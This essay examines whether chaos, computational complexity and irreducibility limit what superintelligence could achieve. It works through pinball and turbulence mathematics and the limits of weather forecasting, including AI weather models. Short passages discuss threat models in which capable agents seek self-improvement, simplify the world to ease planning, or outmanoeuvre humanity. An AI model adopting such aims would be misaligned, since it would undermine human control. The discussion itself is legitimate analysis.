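# Do chaos, computational complexity and irreducibility cap the returns to intelligence?

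## What would it mean for intelligence to hit a cap?

How much a mind could achieve by being cleverer is an old philosophical question, and research on artificial intelligence has made it a practical one. The practical question is about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks but still subject to physical law. Some writers hold that such a system would soon reach limits that no amount of thinking could overcome. They appeal to chaos theory, to the theory of how long computations take, and to the idea that some processes can't be predicted by any shortcut. Their opponents mostly accept the same mathematics but deny that it implies much about how powerful such a system could be.

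### Returns, headroom and caps

The returns to intelligence are how much more of its goals an agent achieves for each increase in its cognitive ability. The phrase comes from economics. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as a factor of production, like labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, he suggests that cleverer particle physicists might not help much, because the field has plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei lists five things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, the constraints that people impose, and physical law. Chaos falls under intrinsic complexity, so even a complete account of chaos would cover only part of what limits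 an intelligent agent.

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task with little headroom. Some are so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, such as tic-tac-toe, where most children learn to force a draw. Others are so hard that nobody can do them well, however intelligent. Their companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), gives pinball as an example of the hard kind, because nobody can plan a shot several bounces ahead. Chess falls between the two. The best machine has beaten the best human since 1997, so there was headroom above human play.

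A hard cap is a level of performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed. Diminishing returns are a weaker condition, in which each further increase in intelligence adds less than the one before, but the gains need never stop. Suppose performance P depends on intelligence I. If P = log₂ I, every doubling of intelligence adds one unit, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2. Returns diminish steeply, but P still eventually exceeds any given level. If instead P = 1 − 1/I, performance is capped at 1. An agent at I = 2 has reached half of the cap, and an agent at I = 100 has reached 99 per cent of it. The formula doesn't specify where humans fall, so even after proving that a cap exists, we would usually need measurements to show that people are close to it.

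Heninger and Johnson switch rather freely between the two ideas, speaking of "ceilings" and then concluding that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns. They note that how far ahead one can predict grows only logarithmically as the initial error shrinks, but a logarithm still grows without limit. The ceiling in their argument comes from a separate physical claim, that measurement error can never shrink below the atomic scale.

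François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, places the cap on intelligence itself, whereas Heninger and Johnson are concerned with what intelligence can obtain from the world. In posts quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. Improving it, he says, is like making a ball rounder, and at some point the ball is round enough. Chollet grants that machines will have more speed and memory than people, though he thinks people can get much of that from external tools. An agent could therefore reach his optimum and still gain from faster hardware.

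A cap that holds under fixed conditions may lift once an agent can change those conditions. Amodei expects many constraints that are hard in the short run to soften later, for example when a clever agent designs an instrument that supplies the missing data.

### Laplace's intellect and three obstacles to it

The idea that intelligence has unlimited returns has a famous source in the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intellect, in the translation that Heninger and Johnson quote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace thought human astronomy was a feeble example of the same power, and that the human mind, for all its progress, would stay infinitely far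 from it.

This suggests that more intelligence is always useful. If the world is that regular, then there is a lot of room for improvement between the astronomer and the intellect, and every gain in intelligence along the way brings more foresight, which helps with nearly any goal.

But Laplace assumes that his intellect has the complete laws, the complete data, and the power to calculate with them. Only the last is intelligence in the ordinary sense. Chaos undermines the assumption of complete data, while computational complexity and irreducibility undermine the assumption about calculation.

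In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they dominate the outcome. No instrument measures the starting state perfectly, so forecasts eventually fail even when the forecaster knows the laws exactly.

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Finding the shortest route through many cities is the usual example. All the facts may be known, but the number of possible answers grows very rapidly with the size of the problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of that size.

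A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step. This can be true even when the rules are simple and fully known and the starting state is known exactly.

All three obstacles concern exact answers, but people very often want only approximate ones. Coarse-graining means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale variables. Physicists can describe a gas without tracking its individual molecules, because temperature and pressure follow their own laws. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring can still say how wet spring usually is.

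Coarse-graining works when fine detail averages out but fails when it gets amplified. Heninger and Johnson illustrate this with models of the brain. A modeller would like to represent each neuron with a few variables. If the neuron is itself chaotic, those variables may not be enough, and the modeller would have to include its proteins, and perhaps even atoms if the proteins amplify still smaller disturbances. Statistical forecasts can fail too. Some chaotic systems are non-stationary, meaning their long-run statistics drift unpredictably, and others are multistable, meaning they settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Whether a smarter agent gains from a coarse description therefore depends on the system.

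### The argument in steps

Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lays out the version of the argument that rests on hard computational problems, in eight steps, before attacking most of them. With chaos and irreducibility added, the general form is shorter:

1. An agent reaches its goals by predicting what its actions will lead to, or by searching for the best plan.
2. Many of the systems and problems that matter most resist prediction or resist optimisation.
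3. Where they do, even a great increase in intelligence buys only a slightly longer forecast, or the solution of a slightly larger problem.
4. A slightly better forecast or solution brings only slightly more of what the agent wants.
5. So, not far above the human level, extra intelligence gains little.

Mathematics bears only on steps 2 and 3, and it is not enough to establish either one. A theorem about an idealised system has to apply to the real one, and Heninger and Johnson say this is hard to prove for most of the messy systems people care about. Step 3 also depends on what counts as an answer, since a method that cannot guarantee the best route may still find a very good one.

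Step 4 is a different sort of claim because it concerns payoffs, which neither chaos theory nor complexity theory covers. Gwern argues that complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of a problem, but not actual running times or the consequences of solving the problem. For example, cutting the last one or two per cent of waste from a shipping company's routes is a small improvement mathematically, but it may decide whether the company beats its rivals if its profit margin is only a few per cent of revenue.

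The earlier steps also don't support the claim in step 5 that the cap is "not far above the human level". A limit that binds every possible mind rules out omniscience, but a being could be far from omniscient and still be far above the human level. To reach the conclusion, someone has to show, task by task, that humans are already near the limit.

### Predicting, optimising and steering

Step 1 groups together prediction, optimisation and steering, which the replies treat separately. Prediction means saying what will happen. Optimisation means finding the best of a set of options by some stated measure. Steering means bringing the world into a wanted state and keeping it there.

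Prediction has a hard cap that one can write down. A companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the standard way to grade it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability that he gave to what then happened, a rule that rewards him for reporting what he really believes. Suppose that, given everything anyone could measure today, the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8. A forecaster who says p can expect a score of

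0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p).

A forecast of 0.5 scores −0.693 on average, 0.6 scores −0.592, 0.7 scores −0.526 and 0.8 scores −0.500. The gains shrink as the forecast approaches 0.8 and stop there. A forecast of 0.9 lowers the score to −0.545. No forecaster, however intelligent, can beat −0.500 on average with the same data, though better data might allow a higher score.

Steering has no universal scale of this kind, because it depends on where the agent wants to go. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts good predictors, who converge on the same forecasts, with equally skilled generals, who may steer towards opposite outcomes. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating understanding and acting as one concept and so building their conclusion into their premise. Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic. Steering also requires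 feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting on the world. The article's warning against inferring power from predictive skill is fair, but the same distinction means that being unable to predict a system does not imply being unable to steer it.

In pinball, there is a real cap on forecasting the ball, but nobody has shown where the cap on the score lies. Heninger (2023) calculates that an uncertainty the size of an atom grows as large as the table's disks within 12 bounces, which makes planning several bounces ahead hopeless. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, objected that this describes a table with no player, so it doesn't show where a player's skill tops out. AI Impacts concedes part of the point, acknowledging that a machine could outplay a human by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it stays out of the most chaotic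 parts of the board.

Optimising is a separate problem from predicting. A delivery company with a perfect map has nothing left to predict, but it may still be unable to find the best route in a practical amount of time. Chaos and irreducibility mainly affect prediction, and NP-hardness mainly affects optimisation. All three affect steering only to the extent that it needs long forecasts or perfect plans.

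### Who argues what, and what hangs on it

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argue mainly from chaos. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argues from computational difficulty that each improvement in a mind is harder to make than the last. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced computational irreducibility, holds that no intelligence can predict the outcome of an irreducible process without working through its steps.

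On the other side, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, thinks complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor machines are omnipotent. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, observes that machines trying to defeat humanity would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not quick solutions to every hard problem. Yudkowsky emphasizes the ability to steer events towards a goal. He and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that drives the board towards checkmate whatever moves its human opponent finds.

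The camps disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Heninger and Johnson have no doubt that many tasks still leave plenty of room for better performance, and AI Impacts thinks humans with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence. The camps disagree about how many important tasks have low ceilings, and how much an agent loses because of those ceilings.

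By 2026, some observers were also citing the economy as a sign that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Noahpinion describes AI systems solving open mathematical problems while employment held up and productivity growth stayed unremarkable. This is weak evidence for diminishing returns, because slow regulators and slow adoption would produce the same figures. The writer Ruxandra Teslo explains them that way.

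Whether intelligence hits a cap matters most for what a capable machine would try to do. AI safety researchers have long argued that almost any goal, whether curing a disease or winning a war, gives an agent a reason to improve its own thinking, because a better thinker is more likely to succeed. If the returns to intelligence stay high, self-improvement is among the best uses of an agent's effort, and an early lead could widen quickly. If they fall off, the agent does better to put that effort into data, machinery or allies. Amodei took a middle position in 2024, arguing that AI would probably help to build more powerful AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would start to limit progress.

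Even if the returns to prediction were low, an agent might still act to make the world more predictable. AI Impacts points out that any planner has a reason to reduce the chaos around it, since this makes planning easier. It compares this with the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones.

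## How fast does chaos erase what a predictor knows?

How severely chaos limits prediction depends on how fast small errors grow. Suppose someone runs two copies of a chaotic system, under the same fixed rules, from states a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of the system separate. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

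Now let Δ be the largest error that a forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(T) = Δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, so a tenfold better measurement adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the instruments already were. If the tolerable error is a thousand times the initial error, the horizon is 6.9 Lyapunov times. Doubling that horizon requires shrinking the initial error by another factor of a thousand, and doubling it again requires a further factor of a million.

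Because λ is an average, the horizon also varies with the starting state. The climate physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with three linked equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. From some starting states an error hardly grows at all, while from others it soon ruins the forecast. So a forecaster can benefit just from recognising which kind of state the system is in.

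### Pinball, bounce by bounce

Jeffrey Heninger's pinball calculation for AI Impacts shows where the exponential growth comes from. A ball bounces among three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart strike the same disk at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. If b is the distance between a ball's path and the parallel line through the disk's centre, and θ is the angle at which the ball strikes, measured from the perpendicular to the surface, then b = R sin θ, so the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ).

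Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, at least L away, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least 2L/R = 5 times the old one.

In the notation above, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it has grown 5¹²-fold, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the disk dead centre while the other missed it. A launch accurate to a millimetre allows about two predictable bounces, and one accurate to a micrometre allows about six. Each thousandfold improvement in accuracy adds about four more, because ln 1000/ln 5 = 4.3.

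Heninger argues that nobody can launch the ball with better than atomic precision, even in principle. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is a tiny constant. Fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, and the error in velocity soon becomes an error in position. Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't help, because its wave packet, the region where it might be, follows the ordinary path at first but widens at the same exponential rate as the classical error. By the thirteenth or fourteenth bounce, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

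Quantum mechanics sets a minimum error in the ball's starting position, but it is smaller than Heninger puts it. The uncertainty principle constrains momentum, and a pinball is heavy, so a very small uncertainty in its velocity satisfies it. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the errors in position and velocity gives a position error of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom. That error takes 22 bounces to grow to 2.4 cm. Atomic precision is a more plausible limit in practice, since real surfaces are lumpy at that scale and heat keeps their atoms moving. Even ten million times more precision than that would let the predictor forecast only ten more bounces.

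Heninger's pinball table is flat and frictionless, its disks are perfectly round and don't kick the ball, and he assumes that the ball's initial velocity is known exactly. Relaxing these assumptions would generally make the ball harder to predict. Leaving out the player matters more than these simplifications, because experts score mostly by avoiding the chaotic parts of the board.

### When smaller errors grow faster

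In pinball, the forecast horizon is limited only because physics sets a minimum for the initial error δ₀. In 1969 Lorenz proposed a more severe limit for certain fluids. He suggested that two almost identical states become as different as two states picked at random within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues that this is what Lorenz meant by his butterfly, and not the milder chaos of his 1963 model, in which a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length.

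The difference comes from motion on many scales at once. A cyclone contains clouds, and clouds contain eddies. As Palmer recounts, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double every three days or so, errors in its clouds double sooner, and errors in the eddies sooner still. Finer instruments remove errors in larger structures but leave errors in smaller ones, which grow faster and then spread to the larger ones.

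The theory of turbulence makes this quantitative. Energy enters a turbulent fluid in its largest eddies and passes to smaller and smaller ones, until viscosity turns it into heat. Let ε be the rate at which each kilogram of fluid passes energy down this chain. In the standard theory, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941, the typical speed u of eddies of size ℓ depends only on ε and ℓ. The only combination with units of speed is u = (εℓ)^(1/3). An eddy turns over in about ℓ/u, which equals u²/ε.

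A velocity error of size δ is comparable to eddies whose own speed is about δ, and it grows roughly as fast as they turn over. This gives

λ(δ) = ε/δ² = εδ⁻².

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, use this quantity, the finite-size Lyapunov exponent, to connect ordinary chaos with Lorenz's stronger limit. Halving an error makes it grow four times as fast. To find the horizon, write the growth of the error as dδ/dt = λ(δ)δ = ε/δ, so that δ dδ = ε dt. Integrating from δ₀ to Δ gives

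T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/2ε.

As δ₀ goes to zero, T approaches but never exceeds Δ²/2ε. A forecaster whose initial error is half the tolerable error already has 75 per cent of the longest possible horizon. Reducing the initial error to a quarter of the tolerable error raises this to 94 per cent, and reducing it to a tenth raises it to 99 per cent. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, show that the horizon is finite when the growth rate scales as any negative power of the error, not just −2, as long as that scaling holds all the way down to zero error.

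An argument that Valadão and colleagues credit to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly reaches the same conclusion by adding up times. Since u = (εℓ)^(1/3), the turnover time ℓ/u is proportional to ℓ^(2/3), so halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose an error needs one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, then an error that starts in infinitely small eddies affects the largest after

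τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

Learning the exact state of the next smaller eddies always adds another term, but the first five terms make up 90 per cent of the total.

If Δ is the speed of the largest eddies, the integral gives a horizon of half their turnover time, about a fifth of what the series gives. Both derivations use order-of-magnitude estimates, so they support a finite horizon of around the turnover time of the largest eddies, but not an exact figure.

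In real fluids, viscosity smooths out eddies below a certain size, so the growth rate stops rising and the logarithmic formula applies again. Someone with small enough errors could then extend the horizon by measuring more precisely, but only slightly. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second with turbulence on a scale of about a kilometre. The largest eddies turn over in about 100 seconds and the smallest some 30,000 times faster, so each tenfold improvement in measurement would add about seven milliseconds to the forecast. Thermal noise, the random motion of molecules that nobody can control, would also soon limit these improvements.

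### How well established is the finite horizon?

When Palmer wrote in 2024, mathematicians had not proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of fluid flow, have this property. He links the question to the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem about whether those equations always have smooth and unique solutions. Palmer, Döring and Seregin make a weaker claim. They find evidence from atmospheric simulations and operational forecasts that the effect holds for errors much smaller than weather systems but much larger than the scale at which viscosity dominates. They say the effect is intermittent even in that range.

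The result also depends on how a flow divides its energy among scales. Suppose the energy falls off as the power −p of the wavenumber (the inverse of eddy size). The turnover times then have a finite sum only when p is less than 3, according to *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre. Kolmogorov's theory gives p = 5/3. At p = 3, every halving of scale adds the same amount of time, so the horizon again grows without limit.

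According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's own model is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum at the scale of weather systems, where theory and observation favour 3. The steeper spectrum affects the length of the horizon, but the horizon stays finite as long as the smaller scales follow the 5/3 law, because only a limited number of terms in the series then change. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) disagrees more directly, concluding from work with two-dimensional equations that interactions among many small motions can make the large-scale flow easier to predict.

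Simulations support the main mechanism. Valadão and colleagues used a shell model, which represents all the eddies of a given size by a single number and ignores their positions. They ran pairs of nearly identical flows at two viscosities, and in both cases the growth rate of the difference between the flows followed δ⁻² over the predicted range. They then started pairs from exactly the same state but with different thermal noise. These flows also separated, and their difference soon grew along the same curve, so even a perfect initial measurement would not have removed the limit. A shell model is a drastic simplification, but Valadão and colleagues cite earlier simulations of full three-dimensional turbulence that show the same power law.

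Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, solved the fluid equations in three dimensions on grids of different fineness. Errors grew faster on finer grids, with the growth rate λ scaling as the −0.32 power of the grid spacing. This rise is gentler than the −2/3 power expected from the turnover argument. The simulated flows were far less turbulent than the atmosphere. If the initial error shrinks only in proportion to the grid spacing, the prediction horizon is longest at some optimal spacing, and refining the grid beyond that shortens it.

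Experimental evidence is harder to get, because nobody can start a real turbulent flow twice from the same state. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) used an idea of Lorenz's to avoid this problem in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*. They searched a long wind-tunnel record of air speed for moments when the recent readings nearly matched, and measured how quickly the readings then diverged. The differences grew exponentially at first, then as a power of time, and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

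This is encouraging, but the wind carrying a fixed pattern of eddies past the single probe could produce much of the same growth. The expected exponent, 2/3, also relates velocity differences to distance in a frozen snapshot of turbulence. The measured exponent also varied, from about 0.79 for the closest matches to 0.42 for the poorest. Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute the variation to rare, violent events, which have few close matches.

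Even if the cap exists, present forecasts may be well short of it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at sets of simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors, and not only errors spreading up from tiny eddies, may often limit such forecasts. Better observation could reduce these large-scale errors.

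Whether a real butterfly could cause a tornado makes no difference to a forecaster, because thermal noise alone is enough to spoil the forecast. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, deny that it could, because molecular friction dominates at such a small scale. In Valadão and colleagues' shell model, viscosity did shrink a very small disturbance by orders of magnitude before it grew again, and the disturbance could become too small to distinguish from thermal noise.

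### What stays predictable

A forecaster who can no longer say what will happen can often still give good probabilities. Palmer explains that weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and the spread among them shows how much confidence the forecast deserves. *Beyond chaos* (2025), a review of research on turbulence, argues that forecasting such probabilities is the proper goal even for systems whose rules contain no randomness.

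Past the horizon, a forecaster can predict only the system's long-run statistics. In Lorenz's 1963 model, the state circles one of two lobes and switches between them irregularly. The equations are symmetric between the lobes, so the state spends half its time on each. For the distant future, a forecaster can do no better than give each lobe a probability of 0.5.

Imperial College London's *Computation and the real world* notes that, according to ergodic theory, a system's long-run averages can be insensitive to its starting state. Drifting and multistable systems are exceptions. In a 1970 passage quoted in Iowa State University's material on climate predictability, Lorenz describes systems he calls "almost intransitive", which behave one way for a long time and then switch, more or less abruptly, to another way for equally long. Someone who had seen only the first kind of behaviour could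 compute its averages perfectly and still be badly wrong about what comes later.

### Chaos that takes millions of years

Lorenz (1975) warned that the theory by which predictability must eventually decay "says nothing about the rate of decay". For the planets, the decay is slow. Laskar's 1989 calculations, which he recounts in *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), showed that the solar system is chaotic, especially the inner part from Mercury to Mars, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Sussman and Wisdom confirmed the figure in a separate calculation in 1992.

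The same horizon formula applies to pinball and to the planets. A pinball moving at a metre per second becomes unpredictable after a dozen bounces, which take less than a second. If astronomers' only error were one kilometre in a planet's position, it would take ln(150,000,000) = 18.8 Lyapunov times, or about 94 million years, to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. Real forecasts have other errors too, but *Chaos in the Solar System* (2000) still estimates that the planets' paths are predictable for hundreds of thousands of years.

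Chaos also eventually destroys only some of what a predictor knows. According to *Surfing on the Edge* (2007), the planets' positions along their orbits become unpredictable after somewhere between a few and a few tens of Lyapunov times, but the system as a whole remains practically stable. It isn't clear that the outer planets' orbits are chaotic. *Is the outer Solar System chaotic?* compares one simulated set of orbits with a Lyapunov time of about 12 million years to another that shows no sign of chaos over 200 million years, and both fit the observed positions of the planets.

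## Is two weeks the true limit of weather forecasting?

Weather forecasters have compared their predictions with the outcome every day for decades, so weather is a good test of how much chaos limits prediction. The usual claim that detailed forecasts can't reach beyond about two weeks conflates two limits. Practical predictability is how far ahead present methods can forecast, and intrinsic predictability is how far ahead nearly perfect methods could. Better methods can extend practical predictability, but the intrinsic limit would apply even to a superintelligence, at least if it didn't try to change the weather.

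### Where the two-week figure came from

By the mid-1960s, American researchers had built several computer models of the whole atmosphere. They measured predictability by running a model twice from slightly different starting states and tracking how the difference grew. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reviewed these results and judged that small errors double in about five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* explains that this figure came from a model by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, and that extrapolating from it gave a limit of roughly two weeks.

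If errors always double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Halving the initial error then adds five days to the forecast, so the extrapolation gives a two-week limit only for an initial error of a particular size. For there to be a limit that no measurement could extend, smaller errors must grow faster than larger ones, as Lorenz argued three years later.

Other early estimates differed. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, a modeller at the National Center for Atmospheric Research recalls showing Charney a test in which the error kept growing for three weeks or more. The same history of the two-week limit quotes Joseph Smagorinsky, who had built another early model, as putting the limit at "at least 3 weeks". In 1975 Lorenz reported that newer large models generally gave a doubling time of two to four days. At two days per doubling,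 an error grows sevenfold in less than six days. Forecasters have since predicted well past six days, partly by making their initial errors much smaller.

### A nearly perfect forecast, in simulation

The most common test of a global forecast uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. A map of this height, which is usually around 5.5 kilometres, shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather below. To score a forecast, meteorologists subtract the normal height for each place and date, which leaves an anomaly. Let f and o be the forecast and observed anomalies at each point, with their averages over the map removed. The anomaly correlation coefficient is

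ACC = Σfo / √(Σf² Σo²),

where the sums run over the map and weight each point by the area it represents. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0. By convention a forecast has practical skill while its score is at least 0.6, at which point it accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in the observed pattern.

On this measure, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) puts the reach of ECMWF's forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. To find out how much further they could go, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran ECMWF's own model, with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, from three starting dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten 20-day simulations whose starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the atmosphere, then ten more with those differences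 cut to a tenth. Every run used the same model, so the spread among them came only from their starting states, as if the model were perfect.

The runs became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days with realistic initial errors, and after 14 to 15 days with errors a tenth of that size. The smaller errors took three to four days to grow as large as present-day initial errors, and after that the two sets of runs behaved alike. Measured by anomaly correlation, skill lasted about 10 days with realistic errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that forecasters could gain up to five more days.

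In one of their examples of lost predictability, a surge of cold air reached northern Europe in early January 2016, while temperatures across most of the United States were near normal. A 15-day simulation with one of the tiny initial errors produced slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. The simulation without the added error also missed the cold surge.

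To estimate how much even better measurements would add, Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error to the equation

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of the highest level it can reach. The constant a describes the growth of errors in large weather systems, and b describes errors that spread upwards from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms. If b is zero, a small enough ε allows a forecast of any length. If b is positive, the error grows even from ε = 0. Solving the equation shows that removing a small initial error ε₀ altogether would extend the forecast by about

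ln(1 + aε₀/b)/(a + b).

This is finite, and once aε₀ is much smaller than b, reducing the initial error further gains almost nothing. When Zhang and colleagues set ε₀ to one ten-billionth, the fitted curve hardly differed from the curve for initial errors a tenth of their present size. They estimated that any further improvement might add only hours, or even minutes.

Their estimates also show returns diminishing faster than in ordinary chaos, where each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount. Cutting today's initial error by 20 per cent would add about one day, and halving it would add about two. If every halving added two days, cutting the error to a tenth would add 6.6 days, but the simulations gained only three to five.

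All this depends on how well the models simulate the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues repeated one pair of simulations in an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, and the errors grew at a similar rate. They could run only that one pair, for ten days. They also expected finer models to contain more small-scale instabilities, which would make their estimate of the limit too optimistic.

Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected that the ten runs did not represent real forecast errors. ECMWF's operational forecasts add further disturbances, chosen for their fast growth, to the starting states and allow for faults in the model. Shrinking all the initial errors by the same factor also removes the most error, in absolute terms, from the tropics and the largest scales, and they suspected that this produced much of the gain. They proposed estimating the possible gains by fitting a simple growth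 equation to operational forecasts, one scale at a time.

In *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) answered that they were mainly asking about the intrinsic limit, for which a perfect model is the right assumption. They compared their runs with ECMWF's archived operational forecasts and found that the extra disturbances mattered mostly in the first two days. They rejected the scale-by-scale method because errors spread between scales, so an error removed at one scale would quickly return from neighbouring scales.

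The reply is convincing about the intrinsic limit, but Sun and colleagues concede the most important practical point, that better starting states alone would not deliver the five days because the models must improve too. They also accept that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about a kilometre and can fully simulate the rising air in thunderstorms.

### How good are forecasts now?

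Since that exchange, AI models have changed how people forecast the weather. A physics-based model solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air in steps of a few minutes. An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere from its state some hours earlier, usually 6 to 24. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model.

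*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures and need far less computing. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them in daily operations. In tests on past weather, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather, a widely studied AI model, kept its anomaly correlation for 500-hectopascal height above 0.6 for 9.3 days, and an AI model they trained themselves did so for 9.1 days. These are research tests with different dates from ECMWF's ten-day figure, so they can't be used to rank AI models against physics-based ones. But they don't suggest that these AI models have moved the practical horizon far beyond ten days.

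Beucler, Neelin and colleagues are somewhat more reserved in their October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. They describe AI models as rivals to physics-based ones, now including for forecasts about a month ahead, which are judged on the accuracy of their probabilities. AI models can do worse on record-breaking extremes, which their training data don't contain. They still need physics-based models for most of their training data and starting states.

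Some of the apparent skill may come from blurring. Many AI models are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm could arrive in either of two places. A forecast that picks the wrong one has a large error in both, because it predicts a storm where there is none and misses the real one. A blurred forecast, with a weaker storm in each place, has a smaller error than that. Measuring skill by anomaly correlation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so Beucler and colleagues recommend probabilistic forecasts for judging risks.

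### Fitting the starting state to the outcome

The most direct challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, revised in June 2026. They used GraphCast, an AI model that advances the weather six hours at a time, in a version with a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator). Then they looked for the starting states that would have given the best forecasts of weather that had already happened. Their method had four steps:

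1. Run GraphCast for two days from the state that ERA5 gives for the chosen moment.
2. Compare the forecast at every six-hour step with the weather that ERA5 records for that time, and add up the squared errors.
3. Trace the error back through the network to find how it depends on each number in the starting state, then adjust all those numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeat up to 100 times. This is gradient descent, the same method that trains neural networks.
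4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state.

They did this for 732 starting states, at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, and fitted each to the following 14 days. At ten days, the average squared error was 86 per cent lower than in forecasts from unadjusted ERA5 states, so the typical error (the square root) was about 63 per cent lower. Squared error fell in every case, by between 77 and 91 per cent. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

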